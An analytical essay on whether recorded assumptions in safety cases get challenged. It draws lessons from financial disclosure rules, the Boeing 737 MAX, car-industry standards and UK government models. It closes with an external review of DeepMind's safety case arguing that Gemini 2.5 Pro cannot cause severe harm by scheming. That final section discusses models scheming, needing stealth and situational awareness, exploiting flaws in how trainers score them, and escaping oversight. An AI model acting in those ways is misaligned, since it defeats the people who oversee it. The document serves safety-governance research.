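A list can score high and still contain a lot of filler. The 2007 list from Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, is one of the study's examples of specific writing. It named five customers and gave each one's share of sales, which together came to 56 per cent that year, and an investor could use that information. It also cited the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which raises the score but doesn't show how likely a recall is, and it described the risk of losing a supplier without naming any. If regulators scored assumption registers this way, developers could raise their scores by adding the names of software packages and the dates of meetings.

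Companies also have a reason to leave out facts that would help their competitors. Hope and colleagues used research and development spending as a proxy for how much a company could lose this way, and found that companies that spent more wrote less specifically. The extra price movement appeared only among companies that reported no such spending, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research and development, so their entries may be especially vague. A frank entry on elicitation, for example, could show rivals how to get more out of their own models. Giving the register to a regulator in confidence would ease this concern, but fewer people could then spot mistakes.

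A risk-disclosure rule may affect what companies do as well as what they write. *Does Mandatory Risk Disclosure Harm Corporate Innovation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) presents evidence that more mandatory risk disclosure has harmed innovation. One explanation is that companies can describe a new project's risks more easily than its benefits, which makes safer projects look better to investors. A compulsory register could discourage some AI projects in the same way. This could be harmful or desirable depending on the project, since Barnett and Thiergart want developers to stop when they can't justify their assumptions.

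### Rules that ask for assumptions

Risk factors resemble hazards more than assumptions. A closer parallel to an assumption register is IAS 36, the international accounting standard on assets that may have lost value. When a company buys another for more than its separate assets are worth, it records the excess as goodwill. It must keep checking that the business it bought can still earn enough to justify that amount. IAS 36 requires the company to disclose the key assumptions behind that check and, in some cases, how far they could change before it would have to write the goodwill down.

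In an invented example, a company records a business in its accounts at £1,000 million and expects it to produce £66 million in cash next year. The company assumes that this cash will grow by 2 per cent a year for ever, and it discounts future cash at 8 per cent a year. The standard formula divides next year's cash by the difference between the two rates, so the business is worth 66 / (0.08 − 0.02) = £1,100 million, which is £100 million above the recorded figure. If growth is only 1.4 per cent, the value falls to 66 / (0.08 − 0.014) = £1,000 million, the same as the recorded figure. Once the company has to publish both its 2 per cent assumption and the 1.4 per cent growth rate below which the business is worth less than its recorded value, anyone with a view about the industry can dispute the assumption.

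A statement such as "Growth assumptions reflect management's best estimate" would be useless by comparison, and it would not disclose what the rule requires. In a safety case, the equivalent of the 1.4 per cent figure would be how much a model's test score would have to improve, through better elicitation, to overturn the claim that the model can't help a novice. This is harder to work out than a growth rate, because the link between test scores and real attacks is itself an assumption.

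American companies write about similar estimates under their own rules, and the third row of the table above covers this text. One sample paragraph that Dyer and colleagues reproduce is about a company's investments in shares and debt. The company says it considers "the assumptions that we believe hypothetical marketplace participants would use" when estimating future cash flows, but it doesn't state any of those assumptions.

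Still, companies seem to have adapted their fair value text to their circumstances better than the other two kinds. Companies with the most intangible assets, which include goodwill, increased this text by more than twice as much as those with the fewest. High-risk and low-risk companies increased their text on internal controls by almost the same amount. Dyer and colleagues think companies felt freer to judge what was important enough to include when writing about fair value. The tailoring was mainly in how much companies wrote, as the wording did not differ consistently between those with the most and fewest intangible assets.

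The best evidence that a mandate can reduce boilerplate comes from the international accounting standards, which include IAS 36. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States from 1998 to 2011. When countries made the international standards compulsory, reports became longer but contained less boilerplate. These standards replaced existing national requirements, and the result covers whole annual reports, not just the passages on goodwill. The study therefore can't show that the demand for key assumptions worked, but it does show that compulsory disclosure doesn't inevitably produce generic wording. A sceptic needs to explain why the American risk-factor rule had a different outcome.

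One plausible explanation is that the American rule requires an open-ended description of what might go wrong, which a company can write truthfully without giving any specific facts, whereas an accounting standard often requires a particular figure.

### Attempts to improve the wording

The SEC writes to companies about weaknesses in their filings. Hope and colleagues quote one such letter, about the 2009 annual report of Eagle Materials, a maker of building products. The company had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and could not see why the risk was particular to Eagle.

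He was right that the entry was uninformative, but a common risk can still be serious. Every company with a large pension fund is exposed to the markets, and every developer that argues from test results relies on its tests being good proxies. A reviewer who rejected such an assumption because all developers share it would remove one of the most important rows in the register. It would be better to ask for facts particular to the company, such as the size of the fund and its investments.

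The letters and the SEC's public warnings had limited success. Between 2006 and 2011 companies used more specific terms in their risk sections, but the length of those sections grew faster than the number of specific terms. A company told to be more specific can add a fact without deleting any generalities. These are averages for all companies, including many that never received a letter, so the letters may have had more effect on the companies that got them.

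Investors can also use comment letters in lawsuits. Those who sued the bank Credit Suisse, alleging that it had concealed its exposure to mortgage-backed securities, relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticised its 2007 annual report, including the risk-factor section. The bank settled in 2011 for $70 million. We can't know how much the letter contributed to that settlement, but a company has a stronger reason to answer its regulator's criticisms if it knows they may be quoted in court.

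Changing the rule has been more effective at shortening disclosures. Internal-control text reached a median of about 3,900 words in 2006, then dropped to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard let auditors combine two reports into one. The shorter text was not necessarily more informative. The requirements for this topic were so detailed that companies largely repeated them, which explains the very high share of boilerplate in the table. A regulator that supplies model sentences for an assumption register should likewise expect companies to copy them.

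In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long and generic risk lists. A company whose risk factors fill more than 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two. The summary helps a hurried reader only if the company picks the right risks and describes them well, and a company can comply by putting two vague pages in front of an unchanged list. The data in the two studies that tracked decline, by Dyer and colleagues and by Beatty and colleagues, end in 2013 and 2014, so they can't show whether the change helped. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes an alternative: two-way links between each risk and the lines in the accounts that it affects. A register could similarly link each assumption to the step of the argument that relies on it.

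The 1995 law, by contrast, rewards good disclosures with legal protection instead of requiring them. Congress stated in the accompanying report that boilerplate warnings would not earn this protection. According to Nelson and Pritchard, courts have denied protection to a cursory discussion of risks, to warnings too cryptic for the average investor, and, in a case against the medical company Baxter, to wording that stayed the same while the risks changed. But a company doesn't have to list every risk, or even the one that made its forecast wrong.

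That last point reduces the incentive to pad, because a company can concentrate on a reasonable number of important risks without losing its protection. The effect on wording is hard to isolate, but before 2005 companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote longer and more informative lists, as one would expect if the incentive worked. Entries written for legal protection can therefore inform readers, as long as the protection depends on their quality.

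The 2005 mandate may have changed this bargain. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the compulsory list may itself count as meaningful cautionary language, so a company may gain legal protection from text it had to write anyway. Courts can still reject a poor list, but they see only the lists that end up in lawsuits, often years after the company wrote them. For a safety case, court review would usually come after the harm had happened.

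### Where investors differ from reviewers

Thousands of investors may read a company's report. Even if most of them overlook an important sentence, one who understands it can sell, and the price begins to move. That is how researchers could detect an average effect of 0.08 percentage points. A safety case may have only one reviewer, and no price moves in response to what that reviewer notices. If the reviewer accepts a vague entry on elicitation, there may be nobody else who can object.

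A reviewer also has some advantages over an investor. An investor who reads "one of our suppliers" can only guess which one or sell the shares, while a reviewer can ask for the name, request the contract in confidence and withhold approval until it arrives. A determined reviewer can therefore get past vague wording by asking an extra question, though a reviewer with 200 entries to check may not ask it.

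Price movements are also an imperfect measure of quality. They show that readers learned something, but not that an entry was true or that the list included the most important risk. An investor with shares in many companies can survive a few bad surprises, but the reviewer of a frontier model judges one safety case at a time, and one missed assumption could be enough to cause serious harm.

Finally, regulators could not easily copy the researchers' methods. Dyer and colleagues identified boilerplate by finding phrases that thousands of companies shared, but a handful of frontier developers would produce too few registers to show which phrases are common. Regulators could still compare each register with the same developer's previous one. An entry that stayed identical after the developer had changed its model, tests and safeguards would be worth questioning.

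## Whether recorded assumptions get challenged: evidence from engineering and government modelling

Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX airliner assumed that if a particular piece of software misbehaved, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The assumption was written down and specific enough to test, but Boeing kept it while changing the system it applied to. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed after the software misbehaved and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

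### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false reading from either of the two could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and the pilots would then have to stop it.

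The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, examined how Boeing had analysed this hazard. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about the crew: pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls; and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity. The rating determined how much protection the design needed, so the level of protection depended on these assumptions.

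The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumption about how fast pilots respond to FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots had to allow about one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated this as a prediction that an ordinary pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which was not expected to cause difficulty. The first activation on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed lasted nine seconds, which at that rate would have moved the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees.

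The panel found no studies supporting the four-second assumption. The three-second part dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and react to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used the four assumptions for flight controls on all its models. They were therefore boilerplate, but the safety of MCAS depended on them. They were consistent with the FAA's guidance, which may have made FAA staff less likely to question them.

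### Who saw the assumptions and what they tested

Boeing's engineers recorded their assumptions in internal documents called coordination sheets, separately from the requirements database. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this made the assumptions hard to see during development, and found no obvious procedure for rechecking them as the design changed. Engineers can therefore miss assumptions their work depends on if these are kept in a separate list, unless each entry is linked to the requirements it affects.

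The FAA did not receive the coordination sheets, and it received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design of MCAS. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that the FAA had authorised to approve work on its behalf. The FAA at first chose to approve the MCAS safety documents itself, then delegated their approval to that organisation. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it formed this view after the crashes.

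Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as a faulty MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the fault. In a real aircraft, that reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots in the simulator had only the stabiliser to deal with, so the test confirmed the assumptions under easier conditions than a real crew would face.

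In 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS, which it had designed for high speeds, to low speeds as well. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing left the rating unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that the analysis needed no update.

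A separate Boeing analysis covered combinations of failures. For sensor faults, it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered what MCAS would do when a single sensor gave a false reading.

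Boeing also justified keeping some older features partly by assuming that MAX pilots would already have experience with the previous 737. But Air Canada had bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had started on the MAX without flying the older model. A reviewer with a list of Boeing's customers could have questioned this assumption without a simulator.

### How three crews responded

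The first evidence from airline service came from the flight before the Lion Air crash, which used the same aircraft and had a similar sensor fault. The crew corrected several activations before the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched it back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. They landed safely, and the captain reported several of the warnings to an engineer.

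A different crew flew that aircraft on its next flight. In one six-minute period, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully restore the aircraft's balance each time. This crew countered every activation in that period, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

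Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots what a false sensor reading might look like and instructed them to switch off the electric motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The directive gave crews better information, but safety still depended on their response. Four months later the Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor while the aircraft was still unbalanced and hard to hold level. Data from the last half-minute suggest that the motor was on again, and another activation pushed the nose down.

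With the motor off, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and this gets harder at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel. The simulator therefore could not have shown whether a crew could finish the procedure by hand.

The NTSB concluded that the crews of the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB and the panel both relied on preliminary accident reports. Three flights are also too few to show how pilots usually respond, but they are enough to disprove an assumption that a trained crew will reliably respond in one particular way.

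### What the law changed

The panel recommended that the FAA routinely question applicants' assumptions and demand substantive support for all of them. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every warning that might accompany a fault, and the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119(c) gave the FAA 30 days to begin an expert review of the assumptions that it and the manufacturers relied on. The experts had to examine how long pilots take to respond when several warnings conflict, compare the assumptions with operational data, and consider differences in pilot training around the world. Such a review can challenge an assumption shared by the whole industry, which the reviewer of a single aircraft might accept because every applicant uses it. But Section 119(c) does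 not itself require a manufacturer to prove its assumptions for each new design.

Methods for testing the assumptions took longer. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, had a working group of specialists review the recommendations that followed the crashes. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) states that regulators' guidance required manufacturers to identify how failures affect the crew, but that there was still no guidance on validating assumptions about the crew's behaviour. European regulators had published a memo on a related subject in 2022, and the FAA had issued draft guidance on safety assessment in December of that year.

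GAMA proposed that the industry itself create a method for documenting, tracing and validating these assumptions. Manufacturers would test them with a representative set of pilots and include the combined effects of all the cockpit systems, even those the new design left unchanged. They would put the most effort into cases where the pilot's task was critical, the design was new or confidence in the assumption was low. These proposals would have addressed the main weaknesses in Boeing's simulator tests, although GAMA, as a trade body, has an interest in letting its members write the method.

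### Parts designed before the car

Boeing wrote the assumptions about MCAS and also controlled most of the information needed to check them. In the car industry, one company often writes the assumptions and another checks them. A supplier may develop a microchip for braking systems before knowing which car will use it. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, the supplier lists "assumptions of use", the conditions under which its safety claims hold. The vehicle maker must then confirm that its own design meets them.

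The chip's supplier might assume that another circuit will cut the power within 10 milliseconds of a fault signal. If the car's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the vehicle maker can spot the mismatch and either change the circuit or ask the supplier whether the slower time is still safe. A similar check might have exposed the conflict between Ariane 5's new flight path and the unit it reused. Assumptions of use work best when the assumed and actual conditions can both be stated as numbers.

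The arrangement also lets a supplier pass on responsibility with little effort. In an invented example, a list has 300 entries and the vehicle maker needs two hours to check each one, which adds up to 600 hours, or about four months' work for one engineer. The supplier can add another entry in a few minutes and gains some protection if the part later fails in conditions the entry excluded. The vehicle maker can sign all 300 entries without checking them. The standard's requirement is therefore not evidence that anyone made the comparison, and a completed list is weak evidence unless it includes the vehicle maker's own figures.

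### Logs for government models

British government departments use financial models to forecast costs, distribute money and compare policies. In 2012 the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed after errors in models contributed to bidders receiving incorrect information. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* (2013), led by the senior official Nicholas Macpherson, examined how departments checked their models. In 2015 HM Treasury published guidance on good analysis in *The Aqua Book*.

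The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, checked on progress several years later. Its report *Financial modelling in government* (2022) states that every business-critical model, meaning one that is very important to a department's decisions or finances, should have a single record of its data and assumptions, with their sources and quality. Such a record is in effect an assumption register. The auditors looked at 12 case studies in four departments and found good records for some models, but data and assumptions logs were "sometimes missing". They did not say how many were missing, so the rate of compliance is unknown.

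Nobody in central government knew the rate either. Seventeen departments had 962 business-critical models, and the auditors could not find a single body responsible for monitoring whether departments followed the guidance. The Treasury had published the Aqua Book but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it. The Analysis Function, which leads the government's analysts, did not routinely check departments' work and lacked the staff to do so. It had £1.3 million in funding for 2020–21 and bid for £4.9 million for the following year. The Treasury did not review the bid after the pandemic changed the scope of that year's spending review.

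The obligation was also fairly weak. The Government Analysis Function's draft revision of *The AQuA Book* quotes the UK Government's standard for analysis, *Government Functional Standard GovS 010*, as stating that Aqua Book guidance "should be followed". In that standard, "should" indicates a recommendation. The log is therefore better evidence of what happens when the centre of government expects a record than when a regulator can withhold approval.

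The auditors did count how many departments complied with a simpler request. In 2013 the Treasury's review published a list of business-critical models and recommended that departments keep public lists up to date, which takes less work than listing assumptions. By 2021 only nine of the 17 departments had published a new version, and only four had done so since January 2017.

### Who checked the government's assumptions

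Under the Aqua Book, someone independent should review a model. In the case studies, the second reviewer came from the analysts' own team for every model at the Department for Work and Pensions and for most models at HMRC (the tax authority) and the Department for Education. Some of these reviewers had also helped run the model. Officials said managers who commissioned models sometimes allowed too little time and money for checking. Missing logs and other gaps in the records also made independent challenge less likely, because they made a model harder for an outsider to review.

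In one department's 2020–21 accounts, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that only the modelling teams had reviewed. The department corrected both before publication. The errors show that a colleague's review can miss very large mistakes, even in calculations, which are usually easier to check than assumptions about the future. Because these were calculation errors, they don't show that team members also overlook bad assumptions.

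Departments' treatment of the assumptions themselves varied a great deal, as these examples from the National Audit Office show.

| Assumption | What the department did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How private research spending relates to public research spending (business department) | Commissioned outside experts to estimate the figure independently | The evidence for the figure was public |
| How fast claimants move from one benefit to another (Department for Work and Pensions) | Had analysts from related models and experts in policy and operations challenge it | Two staffing models used the same figure |
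| Which tasks benefits staff must complete and how long these take (Department for Work and Pensions) | Planned to gather new evidence, but the pandemic disrupted the work | The basis for the figures was not always clear |
| How much the Ministry of Defence could save by selling and reorganising its property | Based its early forecasts on assumptions that proved unachievable | Expected savings fell by 73 per cent after 2016 |

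The two middle rows come from the same department, which suggests that general guidance and organisational culture explain only part of the difference. The assumption about claimants affected more than one team's forecasts, so analysts on another model had a reason to object if it looked wrong. The table doesn't show whether the Ministry of Defence had logged its property assumptions, but if it had, the log did not prevent the overestimate.

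The public could seldom challenge assumptions because few were published. The auditors searched for information on 75 models and found published assumptions for only 14. Decision-makers often saw little of the uncertainty either, since departments usually gave them a single best estimate. Even if an official logs an untested assumption behind a cost forecast, a minister who receives only the forecast cannot ask about it. In some cases Treasury teams did better by questioning departments about their assumptions and occasionally running a parallel model, which could expose a doubtful assumption even if the department's documents were poor.

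The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) reports that the office's audits were still finding unrealistic assumptions and optimism bias, the tendency to expect things to go better than they do. The office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) followed with advice for departments' audit committees, and the civil service then revised its own guidance in the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Neither later document is an audit like those behind the 2022 findings, so they don't show whether departments now keep better logs.

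### Military guidance on assumptions and caveats

The Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety cases calls for experts to agree assumptions early, which should avoid the kind of delay that left the FAA unable to influence MCAS. But ASEMS Online defines agreeing a document as accepting that it fairly represents the current situation, within the limits of the signatory's knowledge. An expert on engines could therefore honestly agree a list containing a false assumption about how crews behave.

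Other parts of the guidance require a tougher review. Throughout a system's life, people should challenge the safety case's arguments and evidence "in an attempt to refute them". If counter-evidence undermines an accepted argument, the project team should question the whole safety case and may have to take the system out of service. An official who rejects specialist advice must justify the decision with evidence, and a more senior person must endorse the justification if advisers keep raising the same concern. An objection to an assumption therefore leaves a record even when the project team rejects it.

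Caveats can also conflict, so under the guidance, projects should consider how they interact. For example, an armoured vehicle might have a loose hatch and a heater that leaks fumes. Under one caveat, the crew must keep the hatch shut while moving, and under the other, they must open it whenever the heater is on. Each is reasonable alone, but a crew driving with the heater on can't follow both. Two officials who each approve one caveat could easily miss the conflict.

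Assumptions can interact too. In the MAX, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off warnings that distracted the crew, making the quick response it required less likely. A register might list in separate rows the assumptions that a sensor will rarely fail and that pilots will respond quickly. If each assumption fails on one flight in 100 (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in 10,000. If a sensor failure always slows the pilots down, both fail together on one flight in 100. A reviewer who checks each row separately could approve both and underestimate the combined risk by a factor of 100.

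ASEMS Online describes what projects should do but gives no figures on how often they do it or whether accidents fall as a result. Evidence from military aviation is discouraging, though it concerns safety cases as a whole. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that audits found a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases. Too often the safety case was "simply a repository" for evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The regulator found these problems in the years after the Nimrod inquiry criticised the ministry for similar faults.

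### Why some records were used

In the government examples where an assumption was clearly challenged, someone outside the modelling team had a practical reason to examine it. Analysts who shared a figure needed it to be right for their own forecasts. The outside experts on research spending had to produce their own estimate, which took more thought than approving the department's. At Boeing, by contrast, the assumptions stayed in internal sheets, and the regulator's staff saw a summary after the design was settled. The simulator pilots did test the most important assumption, but Boeing chose the conditions and left out the warnings.

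Format seems to have mattered less. Boeing's assumption about speed was a precise number with a source, but a reviewer could still have accepted it because the source was official guidance. A vague assumption could receive a serious challenge if it reached someone with the knowledge and time to question it. Investigators and auditors selected these few cases for different reasons, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

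It is also unclear how much challenging an assumption improves it. The National Audit Office praised departments for how they checked their figures, but a department could consult widely and still settle on a bad figure. The office did not judge whether any individual model was sound or compare the accuracy of models with and without logs.

One of the practices it praised does measure accuracy. For some official economic forecasts, analysts routinely compare the prediction with what later happened, which eventually exposes a poor assumption even if every reviewer accepted it. Analysts can seldom do this for a safety case, because it predicts that a rare and possibly disastrous event will not happen. Near misses are the closest substitute. The flight before the Lion Air crash was one, and it contradicted Boeing's assumption about pilots. To use that evidence, someone would have had to connect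 the captain's report with an entry in Boeing's internal files before the aircraft took off again.

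## What frontier AI developers state now and what outside reviewers found

No law makes an AI developer keep an assumption register, but European rules require part of what a register would contain. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each of its most capable models. In the report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). The developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems (Measure 7.3).

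In the cyberattack example, an entry might be "attackers obtain the model's weights" under Measure 7.2 and "the public has only monitored access" under Measure 7.3. Neither measure clearly covers the assumption that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at real attacks. A developer could include the condition "research shows that attackers don't need the tested skill", or leave it out and argue that nobody could have foreseen such research.

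The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers one of these models in the EU. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the assumptions. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, and four months is a short time to judge its enforcement. People who can't read the full reports also can't tell whether the AI Office accepts vague ones.

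California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models as well as public releases. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. Neither law requires developers to state the assumptions behind their conclusions.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a sentence such as "we tested the model appropriately" is hard to prove false. A developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

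### What companies promise in their frameworks

That study, by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions behind its measures against loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent on this, and ten of the other eleven scored 10 per cent or less.

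These scores measure what companies promise in general policies. A framework applies to models that don't exist yet, so it can't list the assumptions in a particular model's safety case, and a company with a low score could still keep a good list internally. But a framework can commit a company to stating its assumptions for each model, and the scores suggest that very few frameworks do.

The companies also tended to describe major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so better frameworks are possible with existing knowledge.

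In 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers OpenAI's released models and, for some risks, those it uses internally. It is a policy for assessing models, so reviewers would still need a particular model's assessment to see what OpenAI had assumed about that model.

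In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case gives reviewers an argument about one model, which is much easier to challenge than a general policy. But reviewers may still not see every important assumption, as DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

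### How outsiders reviewed DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. In its view, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans (S) and at least basic situational awareness (A), which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. If H stands for severe harm, the argument is:

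- H → S and A
- not S, or not A
- Therefore, not H.

As in the cyberattack example, the logic is valid but the conclusion depends on assumptions. The first line relies on the assumption that a model cannot do severe harm without both abilities, and the second on the assumption that the tests measured those abilities well.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the closest thing so far to a test of what outsiders can do with a frontier developer's stated premises. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

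Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Two of them then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also modelled the system, looked for routes to harm and weighed the test results. They wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counteract the authors' confirmation bias.

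The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. DeepMind may have meant it as research. If so, it is unfair to criticise the company for omitting a hazard log or a numerical risk target, but weak support for a premise is a fault in a research paper too.

### Doubts that DeepMind had listed itself

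The reviewers checked the logic and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which they marked as already noted by DeepMind. Those ten amount to about eight separate doubts, because two appear once for each set of tests. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that its tests might be too specific to predict behaviour in real use, that poor elicitation might have made the model look weaker than it was, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It had also noted that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees, because close oversight is expensive.

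This list is fairly candid, which counts against the prediction that developers will write only defensive entries. But DeepMind published it voluntarily, so it is weaker evidence about entries written under threat of a penalty.

The reviewers' main complaint was that DeepMind listed these doubts without estimating how much risk each one left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind called the doubts important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. A reader could see that the human comparison scores were unreliable but could not tell whether better scores would have changed the conclusion.

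### Premises with weak support

DeepMind's diagram also presented as settled some premises that the reviewers thought were poorly supported. The most important was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the CrowdStrike failure contradicts. The reviewers broke DeepMind's comparison between AI and employees into three premises: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as they watch staff, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's own list of doubts included reasons to reject the last two, but the safety case did not resolve the conflict.

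A second premise was that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support "expert consensus" and cited two works. The reviewers found that these works supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the works, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. DeepMind cited this work for the dangers of situational awareness but left out that part.

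DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers judged that the suite contained about three distinct tests. In nine of the 11, the model had to notice that it couldn't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The premise that the tests measured the right abilities therefore had less support than 11 distinct tests would have given it.

This matters because independent results reinforce one another much more than repeated ones. The reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They declined to give numbers, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose the model is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test if it lacks situational awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would then favour DeepMind's claim by about 86 to 1 (1.5¹¹), compared with about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³) for three.

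The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model couldn't reliably do what these tests required, but only weak support to the claim the safety case depended on, that the model lacked basic situational awareness in real use.

### Premises left unstated

Some of the missing premises concerned basic facts about what DeepMind was assessing, such as the meaning of severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind had written that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers used their own threshold, which included more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident, as well as losses above $1 billion. They based it on the RAISE Act and definitions from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. Other reviewers could reasonably choose a different threshold and reach a different verdict on the same evidence.

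DeepMind also did not specify whether its claim covered the language model alone or included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. A model that lacks information about its surroundings in a test may get it from its instructions or memory in everyday use. The reviewers drew up their own description of a typical deployment, with 11 components, and observed that DeepMind's tests mainly examined one.

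The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. It was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but DeepMind specified no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. During that period, DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities it had assumed were weak, such as situational awareness, which makes a model better at working independently.

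The top-level claim was also much broader than the argument for it. According to the diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but nearly all of the argument concerned scheming. The reviewers found several plausible ways a model could do serious damage or escape effective oversight without the abilities DeepMind tested.

### What a register would have made easier

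A register would have helped least with the ten doubts DeepMind had already listed, since the reviewers could read them in the paper. It might still have made DeepMind record which doubts it had resolved and why it accepted the others, an explanation that was missing and that only DeepMind could supply.

For the weakly supported premises, a register would mainly have saved reviewers time. An entry for the oversight premise would have needed a reference to the "threat modelling and examples" that DeepMind named as support, and anyone could have seen that the reference was missing. A register could have shown the reviewers where to look, but they would still have had to think of CrowdStrike, read the cited works and notice that nine tests were alike.

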